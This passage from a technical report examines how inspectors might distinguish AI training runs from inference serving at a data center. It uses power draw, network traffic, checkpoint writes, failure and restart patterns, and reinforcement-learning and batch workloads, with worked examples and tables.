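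Packet-level records also create a privacy problem. *Whisper Leak* describes classifiers that use packet sizes and timing to detect conversations about a chosen sensitive topic. For most of the models tested, the classifiers scored above 98% on a standard measure of detection. An operator would therefore have good reason to refuse a tap that records every packet. Per-second traffic totals for the whole link reveal much less about users and are enough to compare traffic with power.

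### How little data users exchange

Suppose the example site serves a mixture-of-experts model and each chip produces 1,000 tokens per second, about half the rate of DeepSeek's decode chips. At that rate, the dense example model would need about five times the useful arithmetic per second that the site averages in the example training run. The site then produces 100 million tokens per second. At four bytes per token, the text takes only 3.2 Gb/s. If each token travels in its own packet of about 125 bytes, mostly headers, the traffic is 100 Gb/s. The chips' network ports have a combined capacity of 40 million Gb/s.

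Real services can send even more bytes per token. Cankaya and colleagues assumed 200 bytes per token for what they called a pessimistic upper bound. But *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (Bouazizi, 2026) analyzed measurements made for 3GPP, the body that sets mobile-network standards, and found 398 to 440 bytes per token of streamed text. The extra bytes are labels and other metadata sent with each piece of the answer. At 420 bytes per token, the example site would send about 340 Gb/s, which a single chip's network port could still carry.

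Other media also produce much less traffic than the internal network carries. In this table, the 420 bytes per token and the 1.3 MB video upload come from Bouazizi's data. The other file sizes and all the speeds are assumptions.

| Service | Work done by each chip | Traffic for the whole site |
|---|---|---|
| Text without packaging | 1,000 tokens per second, 4 bytes each | 3.2 Gb/s out |
| Streamed text | 1,000 tokens per second, 420 bytes each | 340 Gb/s out |
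| Image generation | One 2 MB image every 5 seconds | 320 Gb/s out |
| Voice conversation | 100 conversations at 24 kilobits per second | 240 Gb/s each way |
| Video generation | One second of 5-megabit-per-second video every 10 seconds | 50 Gb/s out |
| Questions about uploaded video | One 1.3 MB clip per second | 1,040 Gb/s in |

Even the largest figure for user traffic is about 1/38,000 of the internal port capacity. User traffic would be too small to distinguish from the internal traffic, so an inspector has to measure it at the boundary.

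The ratio of data in to data out varies too much to identify serving on its own. In Bouazizi's data, it ranged from 0.000075 for image generation to about 300 for questions about uploaded video. Even for text, it depends on whether the service streams its answers. Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026), in *A Year in LLM Serving*, published a year of records covering 6.12 billion requests to a commercial platform. The average request had about 5,800 input tokens and 410 output tokens. At Bouazizi's byte counts, that is 29 KB in and 173 KB out if the service streams the answer. If it sends the answer all at once, only about 2 KB goes out, and the site receives 14 times as much data as it sends. Streaming became less dominant on this platform during the year, so the ratio can change without any change in the kind of work.

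### Outside traffic that doesn't come from users

Heavy outside traffic is evidence of serving only if it comes from users, because training data can also arrive from outside. Heim and colleagues expected a large training run to have little contact with outside networks, and the figures for text support this expectation. The example run reads 60 million tokens every nine seconds, which would take about 0.2 Gb/s if the data arrived from outside as needed. A fully busy serving site would send 15 times as much text, before packaging is counted.

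Other transfers can be much larger. Copying a petabyte of images and video into the site would take 22 hours at 100 Gb/s, so it could match the traffic of a busy text service for a day. A checkpoint might be 14 TB, which would take 19 minutes to copy to another site at the same speed. Training split among 20 sites, as in the earlier example, would average 8.4 Gb/s per site, which is also more than the unpackaged text.

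The inspector can usually recognize bulk copies because they use a few long connections to storage systems and send nearly all their data in one direction. User traffic consists of many short exchanges, each with an upload, a pause and a response. Heim and colleagues also suggest using the timing and amount of outside traffic to find out whether machines elsewhere are taking part in the same job.

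A site can also handle user traffic without running the model. It might host a gateway that passes requests to chips in another city. The site would look like a busy inference service to an inspector who tapped only the public internet link. If the inspector also tapped the company's private links, they would see similar volumes of traffic going to and from the other site.

### Serving with few visible users

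The reverse case, in which a site serves users but has few external connections, is probably more common. Cankaya and colleagues explain that a site's external traffic includes traffic to the company's own network as well as to the internet, and that users' encrypted connections end at a front-end gateway. If that gateway is in another building, the serving site may have only a few permanent connections to it. At 50 tokens per second per user, those connections could carry two million answers at once.

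Pooling the requests this way would make it hard to separate individual exchanges, which Pouryousef and colleagues' method requires. It could also reduce the traffic leaving the serving site, perhaps from 420 bytes per token to 4, if the distant gateway added the packaging itself. Even without a gateway, the number of packets is a poor measure of the number of tokens. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) reports that major providers group neighboring tokens and pad their messages to protect privacy.

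Some services also have few customers. Nixon and colleagues found that most models on their platform, including many heavily used ones, received most of their traffic from relatively few users. More than half of the 9,174 models were private. One company's automated system could keep thousands of chips busy through a handful of connections.

Batch customers are even harder to recognize, because they can upload a file of prompts and collect all the answers hours later. An hour of output from the whole example site is 1.4 TB of plain text, which could leave in a two-minute burst at 100 Gb/s. Such a burst would look much more like someone copying a model than like user traffic.

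Agents, programs that let a model plan and use tools, can do a lot of work for each visible message. In Bouazizi's data, a personal assistant exchanged about 54 KB per turn with the program that gave it tasks, but 530 KB with the model and outside tools. The assistant ran on the user's side, so the larger flow crossed the external network. If the operator ran the assistant next to the model, much of that flow would stay inside the site.

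Longer tasks widen the gap between the tokens generated and the tokens sent to the user. An agent that writes 50 tokens per second for an hour produces 180,000 tokens. If it returns only a 1,000-token report, the user receives one token in 180. If every chip at the example site worked for such agents, sending the reports would take an average of about 18 megabits per second, less than many home internet connections can carry.

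A daily rhythm in user traffic would help the inspector identify serving, but not every service has one. Nixon and colleagues found more traffic on weekday afternoons and evenings (in Universal Time) than at night or at weekends. In *FineServe*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found no pronounced daily pattern in 1.48 billion requests to a global platform.

When chips draw a lot of power but little data leaves the site, an inspector can conclude only that most of the chips' output stays inside or leaves in compact form. Both training and hosted agents would explain this.

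### Matching traffic to power

User traffic and power use are stronger evidence together than separately. A gateway can produce user traffic without much computing, and hot weather can raise a site's power use every afternoon without any users. Explanations other than serving are much harder to find if traffic and power use also rise and fall together from minute to minute.

In recordings by Wilkins and colleagues, power rose and fell as requests arrived and finished. They built a model that predicts power from the number of active requests and the latest change in that number. The model first has to be trained on recordings from the same hardware and software whose power it will predict. Its median error in total energy was below 5% for most of the setups they tested, but they knew when each request arrived and how long it was. An inspector at the external link would have to estimate the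 workload from encrypted traffic.

Bytes are probably a better basis for that estimate than requests. On Nixon and colleagues' platform, the number of replicas serving one popular model followed the number of tokens rather than requests. In the chat tests that Bouazizi analyzed, the number of input tokens explained at least 99.6% of the variation in request size. The conversion should therefore work well until the operator changes the message format or the mix of services.

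The inspector should also remove the daily cycle before comparing the two records, because users and cooling equipment can both be busiest in the afternoon. Short-term changes mostly avoid this problem and are common. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the busiest 5% of seconds contained at least about 9.5% of an hour's requests.

Even a site that only serves can show a poor match between power and user traffic. Wilkins and colleagues found that power stops rising with the number of requests once a server is saturated. Batch work may fill periods of low user traffic, and an AI agent may send its report long after most of the computing is done. The lack of a close match is therefore weak evidence of training, but a close match is good evidence that at least some chips are serving.

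### How many chips the traffic accounts for

A close match doesn't mean that every chip is serving. To see why, suppose power follows user traffic along a straight line:

P = P₀ + cV

The line P = P₀ + cV relates a site's power, P, to its volume of user traffic, V, where c is the extra power per unit of traffic and P₀ is the power that doesn't vary with traffic. The correlation between power and traffic measures how closely the readings follow this line, whatever the value of P₀.

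If all the chips at the example site serve users, they might draw 60 MW in a quiet period and 80 MW when traffic doubles. If half the chips switch to training and the rest serve half as many users, the serving chips draw 30 to 40 MW and the training run averages 47 MW, for a total of 77 to 87 MW. In both cases, power averaged over whole training steps tracks traffic perfectly, and c, the added power per unit of traffic, is the same. But P₀, the power at zero traffic, rises from 40 to 67 MW. The inspector could notice this rise only by knowing what P₀ should be when all the chips serve users, and 27 MW of batch work would raise P₀ just as much.

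An inspector can also estimate how many chips the traffic requires by converting bytes to tokens, then dividing by the number of tokens each chip can produce per second. Both steps can introduce large errors. If 34 Gb/s leaves the example site, that is about 10 million tokens per second at 420 bytes per token, or a tenth of what the site can produce. At 4 bytes per token, it is about a billion, or ten times what the site can produce. The inspector therefore needs to know the message format.

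The speed per chip is also uncertain. It ranged from 1,850 to 6,496 output tokens per second among the DeepSeek deployments described earlier, partly because the hardware differed. Serving 100 million tokens per second would take about 54,000 chips at the slowest speed and 15,000 at the fastest. Even at the slowest speed, the example site would have 46,000 chips free, enough to reach the proposed limit of 10^24 operations in about 15 hours. A site can therefore serve that much traffic and still have enough chips for a prohibited training run.

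The size of the operator's customer base provides a rough check on whether a site is mainly serving users. At 100 million tokens per second, the example site would produce as many tokens in seven hours as Nixon and colleagues' platform does in a year. Only a very large service could keep the whole site busy with live requests, so an operator with a modest number of customers would have to explain what the chips not serving them were doing.

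The inspector could extend the earlier single-replica test to the whole site by having the operator redirect requests away from one hall at a time, and by measuring power instead of network traffic. Going hall by hall would avoid a sudden drop in demand on the grid. The operator would also pause any batch jobs and agents in the hall. If all the hall's chips had been serving, its power should then fall nearly to idle. Other sites would need enough spare capacity to handle the redirected requests, which may be the main obstacle when chips are scarce.

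## Checkpoints, stalls and restarts in long training runs

A training run on 100,000 chips rarely goes much more than an hour without a failure, and a failure usually stops nearly all the chips at once. Chips fail in a serving fleet too, but each failure stops only one replica of the model. An inspector who watches a site for several hours can therefore look for moments when the whole site stops and restarts together, though newer software is shortening these stops.

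### Why one failed chip stops the whole run

If one chip fails during an all-reduce, its neighbor waits for a piece of the gradient that never arrives, and within about one training step all the other chips are waiting too. The run can't continue without the failed chip, because that chip held part of the model. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Meta engineers, says that communication software also typically needs a complete list of its members when it starts. The operator therefore has to replace the chip, reconnect all the others and go back to the last checkpoint. The same happens in small runs, such as the 480-GPU run described in *LLM360 K2* (2025), where a single GPU failure meant restarting the whole job.

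If the example site were serving, a failure would remove one of its 781 replicas, or 0.13% of capacity, and the software would send that replica's users to other replicas. Power would fall by at most 128 kW, less than a third of the 0.43 MW of random fluctuation estimated earlier, so the drop would not be detectable with a meter at the grid connection. Large expert groups are more vulnerable because one failure can interrupt a whole group, but even a 144-chip decode group like DeepSeek's is a tiny part of the site. *ReviveMoE* (2026) proposes a way to recover such groups quickly.

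### What each event looks like

| Event in a training run | Power | Internal network | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Rises unevenly over several minutes, then settles into the training cycle | Chips connect, then regular bursts begin | Large read |
| Checkpoint that pauses the run | Whole site falls to near idle for seconds or minutes | Gradient exchange pauses | Large write |
| Straggler (one slow chip) | Cycle slows and average power falls | Bursts come further apart | No change |
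| Stall | Whole site falls to near idle until someone or something intervenes | Gradient exchange stops | No change |
| Restart | Stays low for minutes, then rises as at start-up | Chips reconnect | Large read |
| Final shutdown | Falls and doesn't return to the same cycle | Gradient exchange ends | Last write |

Salpekar and colleagues timed the start-up stages of training on as many as 98,000 GPUs. Connecting the GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 of them and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step then took several minutes because the software had to do extra preparation, while normal steps took about 20 seconds. Tests of this size were too expensive to repeat, so the researchers couldn't average out the noise. Steps of 20 seconds repeat at 0.05 Hz, less than half the rate in the example run.

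Once the chips are running, power can change much faster. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Power Grids and AI Data Centers* (2026) cites a NERC measurement of a 50 MW block at an AI training data center. For about a quarter of a second, the block's power changed at a rate of 1.9 times its capacity per second, which works out to a total change of about 24 MW.

A straggler has a subtler effect. If one slow chip cuts the speed of the example run by 25%, each step takes 12 seconds instead of nine, and average power falls from 94 to 88 MW. The first line in the power spectrum grows from 11 to 18 MW because the chips spend more of each step waiting. When Ardestani and colleagues changed the power limit of one server in a training job, the power of the rest of the job changed too. *MCCL* (2026) cites an average of 72 minutes for slowdowns caused by network congestion. In serving, a slow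 chip would hold up only its own replica.

Stalls can also last a while, because a stuck job may produce no error message. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the communication software may take 30 or 60 minutes to time out. ByteDance's monitoring system checks for problems sooner, for example when a job has sent no data between servers for ten minutes. An inspector with network taps could look for the same gap in traffic.

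A shutdown doesn't always mean training is over. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes training a 375-billion-parameter model in stages, each starting from the previous stage's checkpoint, with gaps between them to prepare data and wait for chips.

### Saving 14 terabytes

A checkpoint has to hold the optimizer's state as well as the model's weights. The weights take two bytes per parameter, and Wan and colleagues note that Adam, a common optimizer, uses six times as much memory as the weights. Together they take 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 TB for the example model. The checkpoint can leave out the gradients because the chips recompute them at the next step.

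Saving 14 TB in one minute requires 233 GB per second. If the 128 chips of one copy did all the writing, each would send 109 GB. If all the copies shared the work, each chip would send only 140 MB, less than 0.5% of the gradients it sends in one training step. The amount per chip varies within a run. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation* gives a range of 1 MB to 4 GB per GPU for Meta's Llama 3. An inspector would therefore do better to tap the links into the storage system, where the whole checkpoint arrives.

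This write rate is realistic. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) reports that DeepSeek's servers each wrote more than 10 GiB per second. At that speed, about 22 servers could save the example model in a minute if the storage system kept up.

### How often to save

Frequent saves take time away from training, but after a failure the run has to repeat everything since the last save. Let T be the training time between saves, s the time that each save stops the run, and M the mean time between failures. The share of time lost is roughly

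s/T + T/(2M)

The first term is the cost of saving. The second is the repeated work, since a failure comes on average halfway between two saves. A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second, and the total is smallest when

T = √(2sM)

The Young-Daly interval is the time between checkpoints that roughly minimizes the total time lost to saving and to redoing work after failures. With a 60-second save and a failure every 30 minutes, it is √(2 × 60 × 1,800) = 465 seconds, or about eight minutes.

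| Each save stops the run for | Time between failures | Best interval | Time lost to saves and repeated work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 3.1 hours | 19 minutes | 10% |
| 60 seconds | 30 minutes | 8 minutes | 26% |
| 10 seconds | 30 minutes | 3 minutes | 11% |
| 0.04 seconds | 30 minutes | 12 seconds | 0.7% |

*MoFa* (2025) counts restart time separately in its model of training costs. If every restart takes equally long, this time doesn't affect the best interval between checkpoints. The formula for that interval is an approximation that works best when saving a checkpoint takes much less time than the time between failures.

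With the 60-second save, power at the example site would fall by about 75 MW for one minute in every nine. Even a slow meter could detect that pattern, and ordinary serving would not repeat it all day. But operators have a strong reason to avoid such long pauses, because losing a quarter of the run's time is very expensive.

### How often large runs fail

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs at Meta, 47 planned and 419 unexpected. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78% of the unexpected ones. Automation handled nearly all of them, and the run spent more than 90% of its time on useful training.

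More recent runs have had lower interruption rates. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs, compared with 3.8 for Llama 3 at eight GPUs per server. Wan and colleagues list incidents in two ByteDance runs, both on 9,600 GPUs. A three-month run had 175, including 20 deliberate restarts to change code or data, and a one-month run of a mixture-of-experts model had 125, including 31 such restarts. The much smaller *LLM360 K2* run had hardware problems almost every week.

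If chips fail independently, the failure rate grows in proportion to their number. The last column of this table applies each run's rate to 100,000 chips, leaving out deliberate restarts:

| Run | Chips | Average time between interruptions | At 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 30 minutes |
| Meta, later job | About 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 50 minutes |
| ByteDance, dense model | 9,600 | 14 hours | 80 minutes |
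| ByteDance, mixture-of-experts model | 9,600 | 7.7 hours | 44 minutes |
| LLM360 K2, hardware only | 480 | About a week | About 48 minutes |

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an analysis of failures on a 504-GPU cluster, also cites an estimate of 30 minutes between failures for 100,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues estimate 18 minutes, which is nearly three times the failure rate they would get by scaling up their own 32,000-GPU rate. A run of that size spans several buildings, so extra network equipment may explain some of the difference.

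Simple scaling can also overestimate how often runs fail. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a mean time to failure of 7.9 hours for 1,024-GPU jobs at Meta. At the same rate per chip, the Llama 3 run would have failed every half hour, but it ran about six times as long between interruptions. Thirty minutes between failures is a reasonable working figure for 100,000 chips, but the actual interval depends on how new the hardware is and how well the operator maintains it.

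Wan and colleagues list 175 incidents for ByteDance's three-month run. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) links more than 38,000 failures to the same run, but that number appears to cover the company's whole training platform.

People interrupt runs too, especially early on. Wan and colleagues describe a job on 1,000 GPUs that went through 28 separate runs in ten days. At the Llama 3 failure rate, a job that size would have had only about five interruptions in that time, so engineers changing the code and settings probably caused many of the rest.

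### Shorter pauses and partial restarts

Many operators no longer stop a run to save it. With an asynchronous checkpoint, the chips copy their state to ordinary server memory and resume training while other parts of the server store the data. In tests by Wan and colleagues on up to 16,384 GPUs, a conventional save paused training for 7 to 13 seconds, while their asynchronous method paused it for 0.01 to 0.04 seconds, short enough to save after every step. In the example run, that would lengthen a nine-second step by less than half a percent, and a facility meter would almost certainly not detect it. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey (2025), in *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale*, report that checkpoints typically last a few milliseconds, which fits this method much better than a conventional save.

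ByteDance's system sends backup copies of checkpoints to other servers when the training network is quiet, and these would be hard to distinguish from gradient traffic. Training runs also tend to save checkpoints to permanent storage at regular intervals. DeepSeek's engineers typically did so every five minutes in 2024, without pausing the training. Salpekar and colleagues save one every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. A tap on the storage links could therefore record regular writes of nearly the same size even when the power record shows no dips.

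Spare servers make restarts faster. ByteDance keeps them ready with the software already loaded, and calculates that a 1,024-server job needs only four. In simulated failures, using spares cut the average restart time by a factor of about 11 compared with rescheduling the whole job. Changing the code of a job on 16,384 GPUs took 65 seconds instead of 768. A one-minute stop at the example site would still cut power by about 75 MW, unless batteries or dummy work made up the difference.

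Fault-tolerant training changes the pattern more. Salpekar and colleagues split 98,000 GPUs among 12 copies of a model, 8,192 to each, and deliberately stopped one copy. All the GPUs stalled for about three minutes while the software detected the failure and repeated the interrupted step. The other 11 copies then continued at their normal speed. When the repaired copy rejoined, it held up the whole run for about another 100 seconds.

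An ordinary run would spend 44% of its time training if it failed every 18 minutes and took ten minutes to restart. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that their method raises this to 80%, assuming stalls total three minutes per failure. The stalls in their test add up to nearly five minutes, so the 80% seems to depend on two software fixes they had not yet tested at full scale.

At the example site, this kind of recovery would produce a stall of a few minutes, then several minutes with power about 8% below normal, then another stall. If engineers eliminated the stalls, only the 8% drop would remain, and an inspector could confuse it with a failure in one part of a serving fleet. A run with hundreds of independent copies would show even smaller drops. But every copy has to store the full training state, which takes so much memory that Salpekar and colleagues settled on 10 to 20 copies.

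### Serving events that look similar

A large model launch can look like the start of a training run, and the amount of data read from storage does little to distinguish them. Each replica of the example model reads 2 TB of weights, so a large launch could read far more than a training restart. Writes distinguish them better, because an inference service has little reason to write 14 TB to storage at regular intervals, although some services save old KV caches to disk.

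Operators usually update a serving fleet a few replicas at a time so that users don't notice. If the example site replaced 40 replicas every five minutes, power would dip by up to 5 MW each time, and the update would take about 100 minutes. These regular dips could look like a series of checkpoints, but they would be much shallower than those of a training run that pauses to save, and they would stop when the update finished.

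Whole sites can also stop drawing grid power for reasons unrelated to their workload. In Virginia in 2024, 1.5 GW of data center load left the grid within 82 seconds of a power line fault, according to Vercellino and colleagues. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that the data centers had switched to backup power. On a meter at the grid connection, such an event would look like a shutdown even if the chips kept working, but a meter at the hall switchboard would show that they were still drawing power. The inspector should also check whether other data centers nearby left the grid at the same time.

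A faulty update or a broken request router is harder to tell from a training stall because it can leave every serving replica idle. But user traffic would also stop, and after recovery, power use would vary with demand instead of repeating at a fixed interval.

### How long an inspector has to watch

If failures come at random, the chance of seeing none during a time t is e^(−t/M), where M is again the mean time between failures. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the inspector has to watch for three times M. At the Llama 3 failure rate, this gives:

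| Chips in the run | Average time between failures | Watching time for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 9 hours |
| 1,000 | 51 hours | 6 days |

Smaller runs have to be watched for longer, but they also take longer to reach the proposed limit of 10^24 operations. Both computation and the expected number of failures grow with chip-days. The example run needs about 29,000 chip-days to reach the limit, so it should have about 14 failures on the way, whether it uses 1,000 chips or 100,000. At the lower failure rate of ByteDance's dense run, it should have about five, and the chance of having none would be below 1%. If an inspector records power for that many chip-days and the chips never stop together, an ordinary synchronized run is unlikely. Fault-tolerant training and equipment that smooths power draw both weaken this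 argument.

A single site-wide stop is poor evidence of training, because services have outages too. Several stops in a day can also come from a service, since outages often cluster. For example, a bad update can bring a service down several times in an afternoon. Treating outages as independent would understate this possibility. For a serving site that averages one outage a month, it would put the chance of three or more in a given day at about one in 160,000. Stops spread over several days are more convincing, especially if the power returns to the same cadence after each one.

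Checkpoint writes are more regularly spaced than failures, so they can be easier to recognize. An observer could record six writes in 40 minutes if they came every eight minutes, or in nearly three hours at Meta's 33-minute intervals. Both are shorter than the seven hours the example run needs to reach the limit.

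## Reinforcement learning and batch generation, which look like both

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at a task, so it needs a lot of inference as well as weight updates. Most of the chips in such a run may do the same work as a serving fleet, but without users. Other jobs are also hard to classify. Bulk evaluation, synthetic data generation and batch requests are inference without live users, and small fine-tunes are training at a scale that an agreement might allow.

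### The reinforcement learning loop

Each cycle has four stages:

1. The generators (chips running the current model) write answers to many prompts, usually several for each prompt.
2. Software scores the answers, for example by checking a mathematical result or running a program that the model wrote.
3. The trainers (chips that may or may not be the same ones) compute gradients that make high-scoring answers more likely, and update the weights.
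4. The generators load the new weights, and the next cycle begins.

Generation usually takes longest because it produces one token at a time, while training processes whole answers in parallel. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese company Meituan, puts generation at 50 to 80% of each cycle. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) report that generation took about eight times as long as the training step during the development of Olmo 3, a family of open models. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the generators used 68,500 GPU-hours and the trainers 27,400, so 71% of the GPU time went to inference.

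That share depends on how long the answers are. Olmo's averaged more than 10,000 tokens and could run to 32,768. In *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026) limited sequences to 4,096 or 8,192 tokens in most of their tests. When they put generation and training on separate GPUs, they used only a fifth to a third of the GPUs for generation. "Mostly inference" therefore fairly describes runs with long answers, but not all reinforcement learning.

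### When generation and training take turns

In a synchronous design, training waits until every answer in the batch is finished. *APRIL* (2025) calls this the mainstream approach. The same chips can switch between generating answers and training.

Suppose the example site works this way with its 1-trillion-parameter model. Each cycle uses 100,000 answers that average 10,000 tokens, or 128 answers for each copy of the model. At 50 tokens per second, the longest answer, with 32,768 tokens, takes about 11 minutes. Training on the resulting billion tokens takes about 2.5 minutes, or 17 steps of nine seconds. Excluding scoring time, generation takes 81% of the cycle.

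Power should start near 85 MW, since Olmo's generators drew about 600 W of an H100's 700 W limit, and then fall as answers finish. Hu and colleagues report that the longest 1% of answers can be more than ten times the median length, which leaves most devices idle near the end of generation. *Part II* (2025), on the ROLL Flash system, adds that extra GPUs barely shorten the wait for these long answers.

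Chips described as "idle" can still draw more than idle power. If 1% of answers run close to the limit, about 72% of the model's copies will have at least one such answer and will keep decoding with a nearly empty batch. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a GPU with one request drew about a third less power than a GPU with 256. The site's power might therefore fall to around 55 MW, then jump to an average of 94 MW when training starts.

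An inspector could detect this 13-minute cycle with one power reading a minute. The example cooling loop, with its three-minute time constant, would preserve more than half of the swing. The cycle would be less regular than a training step, because answer lengths change from batch to batch and as the model learns.

The faster rhythm of the training steps would be harder to find. It lasts 2.5 minutes and then stops for 11 minutes, so it could fill at most half of a five-minute window. Kimpson and colleagues simulated runs that train continuously, so their detection rates don't apply here. On the network, each chip would send about 31 GB of gradients 17 times in a row, then send none until the next training phase.

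Some synchronous designs run generation and training on separate groups of GPUs, so one group waits while the other works. Sharma and colleagues found that the waiting GPUs still use a lot of power. On H100s, a setting that kept each group at full clock speed while it worked saved 8 to 13% of GPU energy, probably because it slowed the clocks of the waiting group. Saving energy this way would make the power swings larger and easier to detect.

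### When both run at once

Newer systems often avoid the wait with an asynchronous design, in which generation continues while training proceeds on finished answers. This requires separate groups of chips for generation and training. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes software that will not start a fully asynchronous run if the two groups share GPUs.

At the example site, 60,000 generators and 40,000 trainers would be well balanced. The generators would draw a fairly steady 51 MW and produce 3 million tokens per second, enough for a 60-million-token training step every 20 seconds. The trainers would draw 40 MW while computing and 28 MW for about two seconds at the end of each step. The first line in the power spectrum would be at 0.05 Hz with an amplitude of about 2.4 MW, compared with 11 MW for the example training run. That amplitude is still more than five times the fluctuation estimated for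 independent serving replicas, but 0.05 Hz is well below the frequencies that Kimpson and colleagues searched.

The generators could have their own, slower power cycle. If they received new weights after every billion tokens, they would all pause about every five and a half minutes. In one such system, described in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the trainers broadcast the weights, and the generators recompute the KV caches of their unfinished answers before continuing. Recomputing 5,000 tokens for each of 128 answers would take a copy of the example model about 20 seconds. The generators' power might dip for a few seconds, then rise from 51 to about 58 MW because the recomputation is prefill work.

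Other designs update the generators' weights without pausing them all at once. In *Laminar* (2025), each generator collects new weights when it finishes its own batch. Hu and colleagues let long answers finish under the old weights while other generators switch to the new ones. They used this system on thousands of accelerators to train a model with roughly 500 billion parameters. With designs like these, a site-wide power meter would show little sign of the weight updates.

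The Olmo measurements support the prediction that generators draw steady, high power, but they show that real runs can be badly unbalanced. Although the run was asynchronous, its trainers were idle about 75% of the time and averaged only 130 to 220 W. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, dividing energy by GPU-hours gives an average of 212 W per GPU. If these GPUs drew 72.5 W while waiting, the figure Vercellino and colleagues measured for idle H100s, they drew about 630 W while working. That is within the 620 to 649 W that Morrison and colleagues measured during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

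Sharma and colleagues' results also suggest that trainers often have slack. Their controller lowers clock speeds where this barely slows the run, and in all four asynchronous tests it ended up lowering only the trainers' clock speeds.

If the example site's 40,000 trainers had to wait this often, they would alternate between full power and near idle, a swing of about 30 MW. An unbalanced run could therefore have a stronger but slower rhythm than a balanced one. The Olmo figures are averages, so they can't confirm this.

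### Where the new weights go

The best sign that generators belong to a reinforcement learning run is probably how often they receive new weights. A serving fleet might load weights a few times a day. The generators in the asynchronous example would load them about 260 times a day, and each chip would receive 15.6 GB each time.

*LlamaRL* (2025) shows that such frequent updates are practical. It describes a Meta system that sends several terabytes of weights directly between GPUs in about two seconds. It also reports that copying weights through ordinary server memory can add hundreds of seconds to each step at large scale. A delay that long would show up clearly in the power record.

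Weight transfers go one way, unlike the infrequent exchanges in training methods such as DiLoCo. In the system that *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* describes, the generators return only token IDs and a little data about each token. At 12 bytes per token, all 60,000 generators together would send about 0.3 Gb/s.

This difference matters most when the two groups are in different places. *RollArt* (2025) describes a system that generates and trains on separate clusters. If the example generators were in another building, about 48 Gb/s of weights would arrive there on average, assuming that one copy entered the building and the generators shared it. No gradients would cross that building's network, and its chips would be running inference, so an inspector who measured only that building could easily conclude that it was serving.

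Scher and Thiergart proposed limiting each 128-chip group to 1 megabit per second. That limit would stop this kind of run, because each weight update would take 185 days. Their suggested exception, full speed once every 48 hours, would allow one update every two days.

Counting weight transfers works less well if the operator trains only a small add-on to the model. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the original weights stay fixed and training adjusts a few small added matrices. If the added matrices held 1% as many parameters as the model, each generator chip would receive only about 0.16 GB per update.

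### Inference jobs without live users

Companies also run models on large collections of prompts to produce training data, test a new model, or answer requests that customers have submitted in bulk. These jobs compute no gradients and save no training checkpoints, but they also lack the steady user traffic that would help an inspector recognize serving.

Generating synthetic data for a model can use roughly as much energy as training it. Morrison and colleagues used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on a supercomputer to generate and filter data for Olmo 3. They estimate that this emitted 675 tonnes of carbon dioxide, slightly more than the 647 tonnes from all the final training runs. An inspector who treated high power use without users as evidence of training would have mistaken this job for training.

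Offline batch requests produce the same physical signals, except that customers' files enter and leave the site. Vercellino and colleagues recorded a decline in power in some offline tests, but a long queue would prevent this because each replica would get new work as it finished.

Wang and colleagues measured the training-like cycle on a single replica, with answers of equal length. A whole site would show such a cycle only if its replicas started together and did nearly identical work, which is more likely in a short test than in weeks of data generation.

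Bulk evaluation, which tests a model on thousands of questions, should look like a short batch job with a few slow answers at the end. Some evaluations run during training and interrupt its regular pattern. When Vercellino and colleagues trained an image model on 16 servers, total power swung between about 12 and 48 kW, particularly while the model generated test images. That was one small job, so it is weak evidence of how evaluation would look across a large site.

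### Small fine-tunes and distillation

Fine-tuning is training, but often on a very small scale. Instruction tuning for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model took 647 GPU-hours and 1.7 billion tokens, or about 3 × 10^20 operations. The proposed agreement would start to require approval at 10^22 operations, roughly thirty times as many.

Wang and colleagues' recordings of fine-tuning on four GPUs show the same power pattern as larger training runs. Power follows a regular cycle of forward and backward passes, then drops while the software saves a checkpoint. These drops were shorter with LoRA than with full fine-tuning because LoRA has less to save. The GPUs' power peaked at different times when the model's layers were split among them, and at the same time when each GPU had a complete copy.

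A LoRA run can send far more data than its gradients require, so heavy, regular network traffic doesn't prove that the operator is training the whole model. For the example model, training 1% as many parameters would cut the gradient exchange from 31 to 0.3 GB per chip in each step. But Vercellino and colleagues' LoRA run also divided the fixed weights among its GPUs, which had to collect them from one another for every pass.

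In distillation, a smaller student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. If the teacher generates its answers in advance, the job is synthetic data generation followed by ordinary training. If both models run together, most of the arithmetic can be inference. A teacher with 1 trillion parameters needs 2 × 10^12 operations to process a token, while training a student with 100 billion parameters needs 0.6 × 10^12 per token. The teacher would do 77% of the arithmetic, but only the chips training the student would exchange gradients.

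The teacher may also send the student its probability for every possible next token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, that is 200 KB for each token of text, about 50,000 times the size of the text itself. This traffic would go one way, like a KV cache transfer.

### The borderline workloads compared

Cells marked (M) rest at least partly on power measurements. The others are inferences from how the work is organized.

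| Workload | Power rhythm | Steadiness | Gradient exchange | User traffic | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
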